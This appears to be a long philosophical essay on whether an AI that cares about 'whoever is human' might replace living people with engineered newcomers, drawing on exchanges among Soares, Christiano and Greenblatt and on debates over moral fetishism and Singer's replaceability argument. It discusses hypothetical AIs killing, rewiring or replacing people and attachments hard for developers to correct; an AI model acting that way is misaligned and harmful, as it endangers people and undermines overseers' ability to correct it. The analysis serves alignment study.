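Soares thought there were so many different ways to care about weak agents that most of them, taken to extremes, would leave people dead, though he was not sure he would put the probability above 90 per cent. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky warn against inferring an AI's motives from its behaviour. An AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice, because it could have many reasons for acting that way.

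### Asking the people concerned

Christiano thought Soares had made ordinary helpfulness sound much rarer and more delicate than it is. When creatures dislike the help people try to give them, people usually try something else. A few utilitarians, who judge actions by how much total wellbeing they produce, might continue anyway. Most people would ask the creatures, learn that they did not want to die, and not kill them.

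Christiano asked Soares to imagine a weaker species that could communicate clearly and had preferences about as coherent as ours, waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes that the humans, who gain nothing by killing them, will leave them a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure that the humans will remake their society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second was wrong about humans, because respecting someone's preferences usually involves respecting their autonomy, and a helper does not need a complete theory of what people would want under ideal conditions to avoid killing them.

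Soares replied that he was less worried about help that people would reject than about help that they would accept. People's preferences are not very consistent, so they might endorse every step of a series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. A helper that asked permission before each step would not prevent this, because people would agree each time. He noted that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some might commit to them permanently if they had the power.

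That is a serious problem for an AI trying to do people good, but it is a weaker reason to expect extinction. An AI that wanted to avoid ruining people with gifts could give them fewer gifts, or leave them alone. It could also care about how they would like to make such decisions, since that is one of their preferences too. Christiano's argument requires only that the AI not do something people would consider as bad as death.

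Soares partly conceded this. The exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with more or less random goals might keep existing people and "warp them in some direction it prefers", instead of killing them. He thought it plausible that the chance of such an AI caring about existing agents was at least one in a thousand. He had not settled on a figure, and he still thought an AI might wreck civilization by giving people power before wisdom.

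Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI, without a person's informed consent, turns them into someone extremely different or does something to them that they would consider as bad as dying. By this definition, an AI that rewired everyone's brain to approve of it would have killed everyone, even though their bodies were still alive. Soares's chain of willing steps is harder to classify, because the person consents to each step but may never know enough about where the chain leads for that consent to be informed.

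### Niceness and favoured patterns

Carlsmith describes similar care in an essay on how we should treat agents whose values differ from ours. He calls it niceness and sets aside whether AIs will have it. A nice agent responds directly to the preferences of those it deals with. If aliens do not want to die, that in itself is a reason not to kill them, though other reasons may outweigh it.

He contrasts this with wanting the universe to contain as much as possible of some pattern, which might be paperclips or, for a strict utilitarian, pleasure in its most efficient form. An agent that wanted either would replace human bodies with something that produced it more efficiently, as in the symmetry example.

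One of Carlsmith's examples comes from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens. The aliens practised something like factory farming, and Fridman would have wanted their society to change. Yudkowsky still granted that Fridman, being nice, would not slaughter them all as he escaped. Fridman would spare them because they wanted to live. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AIs would not have it by default in any form we would like.

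Carlsmith rejects the view that a nice agent should simply do whatever would satisfy the most preferences, partly because of the problems that sadists and merely possible people raise for it. If the preferences of possible people counted as much as those of the living, an AI could justify replacing us with a larger number of people who were easier to satisfy. Niceness towards the agents one actually deals with avoids this problem.

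He also thinks niceness involves respecting boundaries. He imagines kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips and stack them in their gardens. Their neighbours might think this is a waste, but in a liberal society it is none of their business. This suggests an answer to Soares's question about which preferences to satisfy. A nice AI could often let people run their own lives within some protected space, without deciding what they would want if they were wiser.

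Something still has to determine the size of the space and what may happen inside it. Carlsmith accepts that parents should not be allowed to torture their children even in their own living rooms, and that questions of ownership are difficult. An even harder case would be a planet whose inhabitants wanted to turn themselves and their children into paperclips. Many humans would want to intervene against the adults' strongest wishes. So we should expect a nice AI to interfere with us in some cases, and we might disagree with it about which ones.

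Niceness towards living people also would not settle who controls the future. Carlsmith separates the worry that AIs will kill everyone from the worry that their values will steer civilization. An AI that left us safe on our planet and used the rest of the universe for paperclips would resolve the first worry but not the second.

### Whether reflection would dissolve the care

An AI might begin by caring about existing people and stop after thinking about it more. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised this possibility with Christiano. Christiano tried to summarize the worry by saying that humans respect weak agents now, but if they thought for longer, they would want to replace those agents with something better, since they would see no reason to honour such "arbitrary path dependence". Which people exist is, after all, an accident. If your parents had met a year later,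 someone else would exist instead of you, and that person might have been happier.

Christiano said that if this was the objection, it was a claim about what humans would want after long reflection and had little to do with AI. He did not believe that humans would give up 99 per cent of their kindness towards existing creatures. Utilitarians typically treat existing and not-yet-created creatures alike, but few other people do.

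Habryka did not accept the summary. He expected notions like "agent", "preference" and "existing" to break down as minds learned more, in ways that would differ from one mind to another. He compared them to the gods whom people once tried to please. We neglect those gods because we no longer think about the world in those terms, not out of harshness. Habryka thought a future mind might see care for the beings who happened to be alive in our time the same way.

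The comparison with sky gods is limited, because people stopped caring about them after concluding that they didn't exist, and reflection won't show that people don't exist. It might show that "the same person" is a vague notion, especially once minds can be copied and edited. Greenblatt, who joined the exchange, said he could imagine wanting, on reflection, to switch off existing copies of himself so that the resources could go to something better, partly because he would already agree to this now. He thought he would still want to keep alive people who preferred not to die, so in his case reflection might change what he wanted for himself without removing his respect for what others wanted.

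In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a more general account of how values change, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Someone who cares about the people around her may come to care about a much wider group, and a utilitarian goes further, treating most moral concerns as matters of welfare. Ngo thinks this process involves a trade-off between simplicity and preserving the values one already has, which he calls conservatism.

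In a discussion of the idea, Ngo used a gear to show how attachment to a particular thing could disappear. Suppose you want one particular gear to keep turning. You then learn that it drives a piston and repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms, so no clear line separates it from another gear. It may be simpler to value whichever gear drives the piston, and then you would not mind if someone swapped yours for a copy. In the terms used here, your care would have changed from de re to de dicto, even though you had made no mistake about the gear.

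A critic replied that a broader view doesn't have to displace a particular attachment. An agent that loved Alice and Bob might find it useful to improve the whole economy, but it would do so for their sake. Learning how your friend's cells work, or how her job affects society, doesn't by itself give you a reason to love someone else instead. Ngo agreed that an agent could keep its attachments in this way, but he thought that agents that valued simplicity, or wanted clear preferences across many situations, would still tend to systematize their values.

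Kindness may be safer from this process than attachment to a gear, because it is already simple and general. "Give weight to what existing agents want" is a short rule that covers everyone and still directs concern to particular individuals. An AI could follow it without storing a list of eight billion people. The danger is that the AI would simplify the rule further by dropping "existing", so that it also covered possible people who might be easier to please. But that would hardly simplify its decisions, because it would then have to compare every population it could create.

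Soares has described another way reflection might go wrong. An AI might be nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera, much as people feel a stronger urge to save a drowning child they can see than a distant one. If the AI noticed this inconsistency, it could extend its niceness to distant people or discard the niceness altogether. Humans who notice the same inconsistency in themselves often extend their concern, but an AI would not necessarily do the same.

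Ngo gives two reasons to think care for particular people might last. AIs may be more conservative than humans, because human brains are smaller than large neural networks and learn from less data, and so need to simplify more. Values can also narrow over time, which he calls value concretization. For example, a person may start by caring about friendship in general and end up caring mainly about a few friends. Ngo suggests that an AI that began with de dicto care for humans could conceivably come to care about particular people in the same way, though he doesn't present this as a finding about existing systems.

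Reflection could remove an AI's harmful attachments as well as its good ones. Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to want people dead or altered for its own sake, partly because on reflection they would probably prefer goals that are less specific than ones about the condition of the humans now alive. This is also a reason to doubt that an AI would keep a special fondness for those humans. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI would keep kindness in Christiano's sense, which isn't defined in terms of humans or the present generation and applies to them only because they exist and are weak.

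## Whether caring under a description is a fetish

Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether caring under a description is a defect, though they have discussed the description "right" rather than "human". In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith compared people who want to do particular things that happen to be right with people who want to do whatever is right. He thought that someone whose only basic moral desire was to do whatever is right had "a fetish or moral vice". If the same holds for "human", an AI that cared about whoever counts as human would care in a defective way even if it never replaced anyone.

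### A voter who changes her mind

Smith was trying to settle a dispute about how moral judgements motivate people. Internalists hold that anyone who judges an act right has some motive to do it, unless she suffers from weakness of will, despair or another failure of practical reason. Externalists hold that the judgement motivates her only in combination with a separate desire, so someone could sincerely judge an act right, have no motive to do it and still be fully rational.

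Zhang (2021), in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, retells Smith's main example. A voter has always judged it right to vote for the libertarians and has wanted to do so. A friend then convinces her that she should vote for the social democrats. If she is good and strong-willed, she will come to want to vote for them. Smith's argument runs as follows:

1. A good and strong-willed person's motives reliably change when her moral judgements do.
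2. If judgements do not motivate by themselves, some desire she already had must explain the change.
3. A desire for a particular act cannot explain it, because the act she wanted before the conversation was voting libertarian.
4. So externalists must say that she wanted all along to do whatever is right, and that she now wants to vote for the social democrats only as a way of doing that.
5. But good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends. Someone whose only basic moral desire is to do whatever is right is a fetishist.
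6. So externalism gives a false picture of good people, and we should reject it.

Internalists explain the voter's change more simply. In a rational person, the new judgement produces a direct desire to vote for the social democrats, and no general desire has to come first.

Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, rejects the argument but makes clear what the fetishist would have to want. In the notation used earlier for boats, the two desires are:

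- De re: ∃x (I believe that x is right ∧ I want to do x)
- De dicto: I want that ∀x (x is right → I do x)

The de dicto desire must be a desire to do every act that is right, so it needs a universal quantifier (∀x). Someone who wanted only to do at least one right act could return a library book and then vote however he liked, so this weaker desire would not make his motives follow his judgements.

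### One thought too many

Smith borrowed an example from Bernard Williams to argue that the general desire is a fetish. A man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. Some moral theorists would have him think that she is his wife and that morality permits a man to save his wife in such situations. Williams said this gave the man "one thought too many". His wife would hope that the thought of her was enough to move him. Smith concluded that a good person responds to what matters in a situation as directly as a good husband responds to his wife, and that a general desire to do right would make this response indirect.

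In *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, Carbonell (2013) accepts that it often matters whether we care about something directly. If Americans switched to driving on the left tomorrow, a sensible driver would switch too, without caring about the left for its own sake. That is fine for a convention, but if she hit an animal with her car, we would expect her to care about the animal.

Carbonell doubts that Williams's example supports Smith. Williams criticized a man with two thoughts, whereas Smith's fetishist has only the thought that the act is right. The husband may also have found the first thought sufficient and checked the second to be conscientious. If he could reach his wife only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children and drowning them, she would presumably want him to consider whether saving her was permissible. Carbonell and Lillehammer also point out that the voter,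 unlike the husband, has had a change of mind. It may be much harder to feel directly moved by a judgement that overturns an old one.

These replies are compatible with part of Smith's view. Most externalists agree that a husband who felt nothing for his wife and rescued her purely out of duty would be missing something, but they deny that wanting to do right must displace other concerns.

### When direct concern gives out

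Lillehammer defends the general desire to do what is right with cases in which a person's other feelings don't move them to do it. A woman who is tired of her husband, and momentarily indifferent to his feelings, meets someone charming at a party and is tempted to have an affair. She judges that it would be wrong and, because she wants to do what is right, decides against it. Lillehammer also imagines a man who has always thought that morality requires little of him, until he comes to believe that it requires him to sacrifice everything, perhaps even his life. We could forgive him for not yet directly wanting to make that sacrifice.

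Direct concern is not always morally better, either. A father learns that his son is a murderer, and that the police will never catch him without the father's help. If the father turns him in, the son will die in the gas chamber. The father judges that he should, and he does. Lillehammer asks why a good person would need an underived desire to send his son to his death.

Lillehammer also thinks externalists can explain reliable motives without a basic desire to do whatever is right. They could say that we don't call people good and strong-willed unless their motives follow their judgements, which leaves nothing to explain. Or they could say that good people have reason to act on their moral judgements, and that rational people are moved by the reasons they have. Smith's own principle implies that anyone unmoved by her moral judgement is irrational, however bad the judgement, but Lillehammer's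 alternative avoids this implication.

*Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco, 2025) reviews other replies. Jonas Olson called the general desire a "safety device" for occasions when direct concern is too weak. His example is a person who invites a self-absorbed friend to a party only because it would be wrong to make the friend very sad by leaving him out.

James Dreier tried to show how an externalist could explain direct concerns. He first described a "morally suggestible" person, who comes to want things for their own sake once she believes they are right, much as someone might come to love avocados. He preferred a model in which the person has a second-order desire to want what is right. This desire produces direct concerns, such as a wish to see the social democrats win, which then no longer depend on it. Similarly, a man who wishes he loved opera may go every week until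 he does, and by then he is listening for the sake of the music. Smith would find a person with this second-order desire self-absorbed, but Dreier thought nobody could reasonably object to wanting to be moved by the things that make acts right.

Bosco adds two cases of her own. Sean would be better off financially under the libertarians, but he votes for the social democrats because he judges that doing so is right and that doing right matters more than money. It is hard to see a vice in this. Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy and trusts dietitians and doctors to tell her what that is. Bosco thinks we would be more inclined to call Haley a fetishist if she cared about spirulina for its own sake. Caring directly about the features that make food healthy would also have to be absurdly detailed, since leafy vegetables rich in vitamin K are good for most people but not for those taking the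 blood thinner warfarin.

Haley's case is less damaging to Smith than Sean's. Food is plausibly a means to health, so it is natural to want whichever food serves that end. Smith's complaint was that a fetishist treats his wife and friends as means to something, which is a much less natural way to think of them.

### Wanting to do right without knowing what it is

A general desire to do what is right can guide people who are unsure what that is, which a direct concern can't easily do. Carbonell imagines a voter who must decide whether to support a higher minimum wage. Economists who care about the poor disagree about it, and she has no direct desire to vote either way. But she wants to do whatever turns out to be right, so she looks for information and thinks it over. Once she reaches a judgement, the same desire can move her to vote. In *One Thought Too Few* (2017), whose title reverses Williams's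 phrase, Ron Aboodi argues that de dicto moral motivation is sometimes necessary.

Smith could answer that this voter cares directly about poor people and wants to know what would help them. That would explain her research if she were unsure only of the facts, but it would not explain why someone unsure whether liberty matters more than equality would try to find out. Such a person is unsure about her direct concerns themselves, and a desire to act well, whatever that involves, gives her a reason to examine them.

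The general desire can also help after a person has made up her mind. Carbonell describes a painter who comes to believe that he must give up his art for a more demanding moral life. He cannot stop loving painting at will, and Carbonell thinks it would be suspicious if he could, because being committed to something partly means that the commitment is hard to lose. His desire to do right lets him change his life before his feelings have changed.

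### Whether rightness deserves the attention

Many defenders of the general desire to do whatever is right say that it can exist alongside direct concerns. David Copp imagined Dena, who cares about her friends' wellbeing and then acquires this general desire as well. She has lost nothing, so he saw no reason to think worse of her.

Zhang thinks Dena is a fetishist anyway. Zhang adopts R. Jay Wallace's definition of a fetish as giving interest and attention to something that does not merit them. Her example is Bob, who loves his shoes as companions and takes an erotic interest in them. He would have a shoe fetish even if he also cared about other things. Whether Dena has a moral fetish therefore depends on whether rightness itself merits her concern.

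Zhang argues that rightness does not give a virtuous person a reason to act. On this view, she acts for the same reasons that make her act right. If she helps a stranger because he needs help, his need is also what makes helping him right. If rightness were one of her reasons, it would also be one of the things that make the act right, but an act cannot be right because it is right. Zhang concludes that someone who values rightness for itself values the wrong thing.

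Carbonell rejects this conclusion. She argues that an act's rightness is itself a reason to do it, in addition to the features that make it right. If she is correct, a person who attends to rightness is attending to a reason to act. Howard (2021) explains the opposing view in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* by comparing rightness to tallness. Tallness does not itself have a height, and rightness may likewise only measure how strongly moral reasons support an act. On this view, someone who wanted rightness itself would want the measure instead of the moral reasons it measures.

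The comparison makes Zhang's view plausible, but it also suggests that the argument counts much less against using judgements of rightness as a guide than against valuing rightness for itself. Body temperature readings have no value in themselves, yet a nurse who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient is right to watch them closely. Similarly, a person unsure which moral reasons are strongest can use her best judgement of what is right.

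Teemu Toppinen also defended Smith's argument. He argued that, under internalism, a good person can act on the reasons that make an act right and be no less virtuous for also thinking that it is right. But Bosco reports that he granted that acting on a de dicto desire may be "morally preferable and reasonable" in some situations, such as when resisting temptation. So a defender of Smith can accept that the de dicto desire is useful.

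### A third reading

Howard thinks the dispute has overlooked a third meaning of "wants to do what is right". The linguist Janet Fodor had found that sentences about wanting have a reading that is neither the usual de re reading nor the de dicto one. Suppose a Big Kahuna burger is by definition any burger with a slice of pineapple and yellow hibiscus sauce. Jules tries one and craves more burgers that taste like it. He has no particular burger in mind and has never heard the name, but he still wants a Big Kahuna burger, because the features he craves are the ones that make a burger a Big Kahuna.

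Similarly, someone might want to do acts of the kind that is right, because of the features that make them right, without thinking of them as "right". Howard argues that this third kind of desire combines the advantages of the two familiar readings. Kant's shopkeeper gives honest change only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He has the de re desire, since he wants to do a particular thing that is right, but he deserves no moral credit. He lacks the third kind of desire because honesty itself doesn't attract him. A person who has it is also not alienated from what matters, because that is what motivates her.

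Paulina Sliwa argues that people moved by features that usually make an act right do right only by accident, because those features can fail to make an act right. For example, dividing disputed land fairly may be wrong if it leads to catastrophe, but someone attracted to fairness alone would divide it anyway. Howard therefore requires that the person be drawn to acts whose right-making features are strong enough to outweigh what counts against them. This comes close to wanting to do whatever is right, described differently, although Howard says the person needs no belief about why such acts are right. He does not endorse the view, because it depends on contestable claims about what makes reports of desires true.

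The third reading applies to care for humans too. An AI might never use the concept "human" and still want anyone with the features that make someone human to fare well. Developers who searched such a system for the concept might find nothing and wrongly conclude that it cared about particular individuals. But it would care about any newcomer with the same features, just as Jules would be satisfied with the next burger that had pineapple and hibiscus sauce.

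### From "right" to "human"

Smith's test and the substitution test detect different things. Smith listed what good people care about directly, including honesty, justice, equality, the "weal and woe" of their children and friends, and the wellbeing of their fellows. Most of these are general. Someone can care about the wellbeing of her fellows directly, not out of a desire to do right, and still see no loss if an equally happy person replaces one of them. Even "their children" could mean these particular children or whichever children they have.

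The AI in the earlier example that replaced three people with engineered humans cared directly about human welfare. It didn't consider whether its plan was right, so Smith's charge of fetishism doesn't apply to it.

| What the agent basically wants | Is it a fetish by Smith's test? | What the agent counts as lost if an equally good newcomer replaces someone |
|---|---|---|
| To do whatever is right | Yes | Nothing in the person as such, though the agent may judge the act wrong |
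| That there be as much human welfare as possible | No | Nothing |
| That whoever is human fare well | No, if this desire is not derived from a desire to do right | Nothing |
| That this person fare well | No | This person |

A moral fetishist, whose one basic desire is to do what is right, could therefore be less dangerous to the people around him than someone who cares directly about welfare. If the fetishist believed that killing people to make room for happier ones was wrong, his desire to do right would stop him, but nothing in the other agent's concern for welfare would prevent the killing.

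Smith's charge is also harder to apply to "human" than to "right". An act is right because of other features, such as relieving someone's pain, and those features seem to deserve the concern that a fetishist gives to rightness. It is less clear which features play that role for "human". If people matter because they can suffer, love and make plans, then an AI that valued humanity as such would overlook what matters, and Smith's charge would have some force. An AI that cared directly about suffering, love and plans would avoid the charge, but it could still regard each person as replaceable. If each person matters as an individual, both kinds of AI overlook what matters.

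*Moral Fetishism and Right-Making-Features Desires*, a conference talk listed without a speaker's name (Australasian Association of Philosophy [AAP], 2026), takes the demand for particularity much further. Its abstract argues that wanting to do an act because of its right-making feature is as fetishistic as wanting to do it because it is right. Either desire disconnects the agent from the particular act, since any other act with the same feature would satisfy it. The speaker adds that the notion of fetishism would collapse if either desire were not fetishistic.

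This has the same structure as the worry about replacing people, but it is much less convincing when applied to acts. A doctor who wants to relieve pain has no reason to be attached to a particular act of relieving it when another would help the same patient equally. Her patient already exists and would lose the life he has under way if someone else took his place, whereas the act doesn't exist until she performs it. One can think that people deserve care as particular individuals without thinking that acts do.

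Grant (2023) draws a distinction in *Wanting to Do What's Right* that carries over better. Grant thinks the fetishist wants to do what is right whatever rightness might be, while a good person wants to do what is right only if her idea of right action is at least roughly correct. If rightness turned out to consist in cruelty, the fetishist would become cruel and the good person would not.

An AI might likewise care about whoever is human, whatever being human turns out to be. If it concluded that having human DNA made something human, it would accept the unfeeling substitutes that Barrington describes. An AI whose care depended on humans being roughly the thinking, feeling creatures we take them to be would not accept the substitutes merely because they had human DNA. But this condition would protect people only if the AI then went on caring about the thinking, feeling creatures, rather than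 ceasing to care.

### Poor motives and dangerous ones

Smith's charge concerns the quality of a motive. The husband in Williams's example rescues his wife whether he has one thought or two, and his critics only think less of him for the second. The later debate has focused even more on motives, and Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, describes it as a dispute about which ones make an act praiseworthy. Kant thought acts deserve praise when they are done from duty. On the view that has displaced his, acts deserve it when they are done for the reasons that make them right.

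People who live alongside a powerful AI have more urgent concerns than whether it deserves praise. Most would accept its protection even if its motives were second-rate. Being rescued matters more to the drowning woman than her husband's reason for jumping in, even if that reason disappoints her.

Each kind of motive can lead an agent to act badly in its own way. A desire to do whatever is right is only as safe as the beliefs that guide it. In Carbonell's example, someone who thinks that beating up homeless people is right will want to beat them up for that reason. Direct care doesn't depend on a moral theory, but it can resist correction. The murderer's father would have been more dangerous to the public if love for his son had been his only motive. An AI devoted to a few particular people might protect them at everyone else's expense.

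Substitution is a different danger, and it would remain even if an AI cared directly and sincerely about whoever is human, without any thought of duty. Whether de dicto motives are fetishistic therefore does not determine whether de dicto care for humans is safe.

### Correcting a mistake about who counts

The defence of de dicto motives is useful to a developer. Carbonell's voter can learn that she was wrong and act on it, because what she wants is not tied to her current opinion. Similarly, an AI that cares about whoever is human can learn that it was wrong about who is human and act on that.

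Suppose an earthquake buries a house, and a rescue system has a register listing three residents. A neighbour mentions a lodger in the cellar. If the system cared about whoever is human, it would have a reason to dig for the lodger as soon as it believed the neighbour. If it cared only about the three people on the register as individuals, it would have a reason only if one of them wanted the lodger saved. Suppose the system is also protecting a figure under a table, then learns that it is a shop mannequin. A system that cared under a description would move on to someone who needed help, while one that cared about that particular object would stay with it.

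The same flexibility matters for graver errors. A slave owner who cared about all humans but denied that his slaves were fully human was making a mistake by his own standard, and evidence could show him that. The same evidence would give a slave owner who cared only about his own family no reason to change, because he was not making that mistake.

But "human" allows less correction than "right". The word "right" leaves open what makes acts right, so a person who wants to do right can discover that she has been wrong about the importance of equality, or about how to treat animals. A system that cares about whoever is human can discover that someone is human, but that care alone can't lead it to discover that a being who isn't human also matters. It also can't correct a faulty concept of "human" by looking more carefully at who fits it. If it had learned that being human was a matter of DNA,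 more evidence would only help it identify who has that DNA.

A system that cares about whoever fits a description will care about both the lodger and the engineered newcomer, because both fit it, even though the system had not known about either of them. In the lodger's case this is a benefit, because saving him doesn't require giving anyone up. It becomes a problem when the system treats the newcomer as a reason to give someone else up.

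Dreier's second-order desire, which he proposed for a different purpose, suggests a way to keep the benefit without that danger. A developer could aim for a system that wants to come to care, for their own sake, about each person it recognizes as human. The description would determine whom the system began to care about, and the care would then stay with the individual. Carbonell reports that Sigrun Svavarsdottir described a similar change in people, in which a desire first derived from the wish to be moral could later operate independently of it. Such a system would accept the lodger and a newborn child as readily as a system with purely de dicto care would, and it would count the loss of any of them as a loss.

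This would also make it less able to correct mistakes. If it became attached to the mannequin, it might stay attached even after learning that the mannequin wasn't human. Dreier's voter has to lose her old wish for a libertarian victory as well as gain a new wish. But a general desire strong enough to remove mistaken attachments could also remove sound ones if the system's concept of "human" shifted. A developer might therefore want attachments that form easily and are hard to lose, since guarding a mannequin wastes effort while abandoning a person may kill them. Like the painter's love of his art, such attachments would also be hard for anyone else to remove, including developers who had found that the system was attached to the wrong things.

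## Whether one person can be replaced by another without loss

The case for giving an AI attachments to particular people is strongest if something is lost whenever one person replaces another. Some philosophers instead accept replaceability, the thesis that ending one life and starting another at least as good makes nothing worse. If this thesis is true, a system that cared only about whoever counts as human could replace people in this way without overlooking anything of value.

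### The pig's interest in bacon

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." People who eat bacon are responsible for the deaths of pigs, but farmers would not breed those pigs if nobody ate bacon, so each death makes room for another pleasant life. Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument and explains that it depends on whose welfare counts.

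On the total view, we should maximize the sum of welfare, even by creating beings who would otherwise never exist. On the prior existence view, we should consider only those who exist already or will exist whatever we decide. The total view leads to replaceability in three steps:

1. Only experiences such as pleasure are good in themselves.
2. Two outcomes with the same sum of welfare are equally good, whoever has the experiences.
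3. So if someone dies painlessly, and a newcomer enjoys as much welfare as the dead person would have had, the outcome is no worse.

*The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* separates two ways in which a good life might offset an early death. The animal might be better off with a short, happy life than with none, or its death might harm it but the benefit to the world might make up for that harm. A farmer can appeal to either, but an AI that replaced the people now alive could appeal only to the second, because it did not bring those people into existence.

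Singer points out that the argument has consequences its defenders would not welcome. If it is good to have as many happy beings as possible, we should eliminate almost all humans to make room for far more small, happy animals, much as Barrington's AI would make room for super-beneficiaries. Singer also imagines parents who order a clone of their child as an organ donor. Scientists alter the clone so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's, carers keep it happy, and surgeons eventually kill it painlessly. By Stephen's reasoning, nobody has a stronger interest than the clone in the demand for organs. Singer thinks such cases make the argument less appealing but do not refute it, because its critics have not solved the problems to which the total view offers a consistent answer.

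### Choosing who will exist

Derek Parfit described one of these problems in a story about two women that Singer retells. One is three months pregnant, and the fetus has a defect that will make the child's life much worse, though still worth living. A harmless pill would cure it. The other woman is not yet pregnant. Any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same defect, which can't be cured, but if she waits, her child will be healthy. In the story, the pregnant woman refuses the pill and the other woman refuses to wait.

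The child whose mother refused the pill can complain that she could have been healthy, but the child whose mother refused to wait cannot, because waiting would have produced a different child from a different egg and sperm. Yet Parfit expected everyone to agree that both mothers acted wrongly. It is hard to explain what the mother who refused to wait did wrong on the prior existence view, but easy on the total view, since the healthy child's life would have contained more welfare.

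In *Voices from another world*, Caspar Hare (2007) instead explains such cases using a notion of what is good for someone de dicto. An outcome is better for someone de re if it is better for that very person, and better de dicto if it is better for whoever fits a description. Hare calls his approach "role-affecting". Waiting would not have made any particular child healthier, but it would have been better de dicto for the woman's child, because whoever became her child would have been healthier. People often talk this way without noticing. A head teacher who improved the school meals ten years ago may say that her pupils are healthier now, although she is comparing two different sets of children.

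Hare also argues against actualism, the view that only the interests of people who actually exist at some time matter. One of his objections is that actualism can make an act's moral status depend on whether anyone performs it. This might happen in the case of the woman who could wait, if existing can benefit a person. If she waits, the healthy child exists, and conceiving earlier would have been wrong because it would have deprived him of his life. If she conceives early, the healthy child never exists, so his interests don't matter and she has done nothing wrong.

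Before conception, nobody can care about a child de re. The rescuers in the earlier example did not know about the lodger in the cellar, but he existed, and a neighbour could have told them about him. No one could tell them about a particular child who will be born in fifty years, because small changes in people's lives affect which children they have. Singer applies this to climate policy. If we keep burning cheap fuel, people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children than they would under a greener policy. The people of the twenty-third century would then owe their existence to our pollution, but Singer thinks we would still have acted wrongly.

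An AI with influence over future centuries would therefore need some care for whoever counts as human. Otherwise, it would consider future generations only as far as living people wanted it to, and it might see nothing wrong with leaving those generations a ruined planet.

But both women are deciding about a child not yet born, whereas an AI that replaced us would be replacing people who already have lives. Suppose the child with the incurable defect is now six. Her mother could kill her painlessly in her sleep and conceive a healthy child. This replacement would also be better de dicto for "her child", but hardly anyone would think it permissible. Care under a description leads to a good choice before conception, but afterwards it would lead the mother to do something monstrous unless she also cared about the child she has.

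### Containers of value

Tom Regan, a philosopher who defended animal rights, objected that utilitarians treat individuals as containers of value, like cups that matter only for the liquid in them. He thought that each individual has a value of its own, however much pleasure its life contains.

Singer uses the same image to explain the total view, on which it doesn't matter if a receptacle breaks, as long as someone can pour its contents into another without spilling any. He warns against taking the image too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist apart from a conscious being. This doesn't answer Regan, because even if pleasure always needs someone to feel it, the total view gives no reason to care who that is.

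Singer's own answer depends on what individuals want. A being that sees itself as existing over time may want to finish its studies, have children or simply go on living. Its death defeats those wishes, and another being's birth does not fulfil them. For an animal that is conscious but has no wishes about its future, being killed in its sleep and replaced by another would be no different, as far as its own awareness went, from falling asleep and waking. Singer concludes that self-aware beings are not replaceable, while merely conscious ones may be.

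The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this distinction should make no difference to a utilitarian. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, new preferences created to replace it should be able to outweigh it too. Singer replied that creating a preference just to satisfy it has no value. People may take a walk to work up an appetite, but they do it for the pleasure of the meal. They don't make themselves thirsty merely because they have plenty of water. He proposed treating each unsatisfied preference as a debit in a moral ledger, which satisfying the preference merely cancels.

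On this model, the engineered humans in the earlier example could not compensate for the three people the AI killed to make room for them. Satisfying the newcomers' wishes would only bring their account back to zero, and the dead people's wishes to live would remain as debits. But Singer sees a serious objection to the model. Everyone has some unsatisfied wishes, so it implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born.

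An AI that tried to minimize debits might go beyond regretting our birth and kill us. Suppose killing a whole population would leave 120 wishes unsatisfied, letting it live would leave 15, and each later generation would leave another 15. If no later generation were coming, the AI would spare the population, since 15 is less than 120. If eight more generations were coming, sparing it would leave 9 × 15 = 135 wishes unsatisfied, so the AI would kill everyone unless it could prevent births without killing.

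Singer avoids the conclusion that an empty universe would be best by adding a kind of value that does not depend on preferences. He thinks a universe full of love, knowledge and happiness is better than one without sentient life. But this also gives us a reason to create people, and that reason might compete with the wishes of those already alive. Singer admits it is not easy to see what to do when the two kinds of value clash. In a response to Singer, Leslie Francis adds that the debit model doesn't fully answer Hart, because other satisfactions could outweigh a debit even if they did not cancel it.

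Singer had earlier considered another combination, applying the total view to beings without self-awareness and the prior existence view to self-aware ones. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) notes that he dropped this suggestion in the second edition of his book. A newborn baby has no wishes about its future, so under either combination an AI that followed Singer's reasoning would have to protect it for some other reason, such as its parents' wishes.

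### Keeping what already exists

Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that does not depend on what people want. According to a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he based it partly on a thing's particular value, described earlier, and partly on the personal value a thing can have because of its relationships with people. He also thought we should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve them.

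His bias is not absolute. A better replacement can outweigh the reason to keep the original, but it does not cancel that reason. A family that sells its old house to pay for an operation may be doing the right thing, but it still loses something it had reason to keep. Someone who exchanges a banknote for another of the same value loses nothing.

Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, replies that people who judge acts by the value of their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. Suppose an old bridge is worth 10 for its beauty and 5 for its history. Replacing it with a new bridge worth 12 would reduce the total value, so there is no need for a special bias. But on this explanation, the town would have no reason to keep its bridge if it could have a different historic bridge worth 16.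 The explanation is also a poor way to protect people, since a baby has almost no history.

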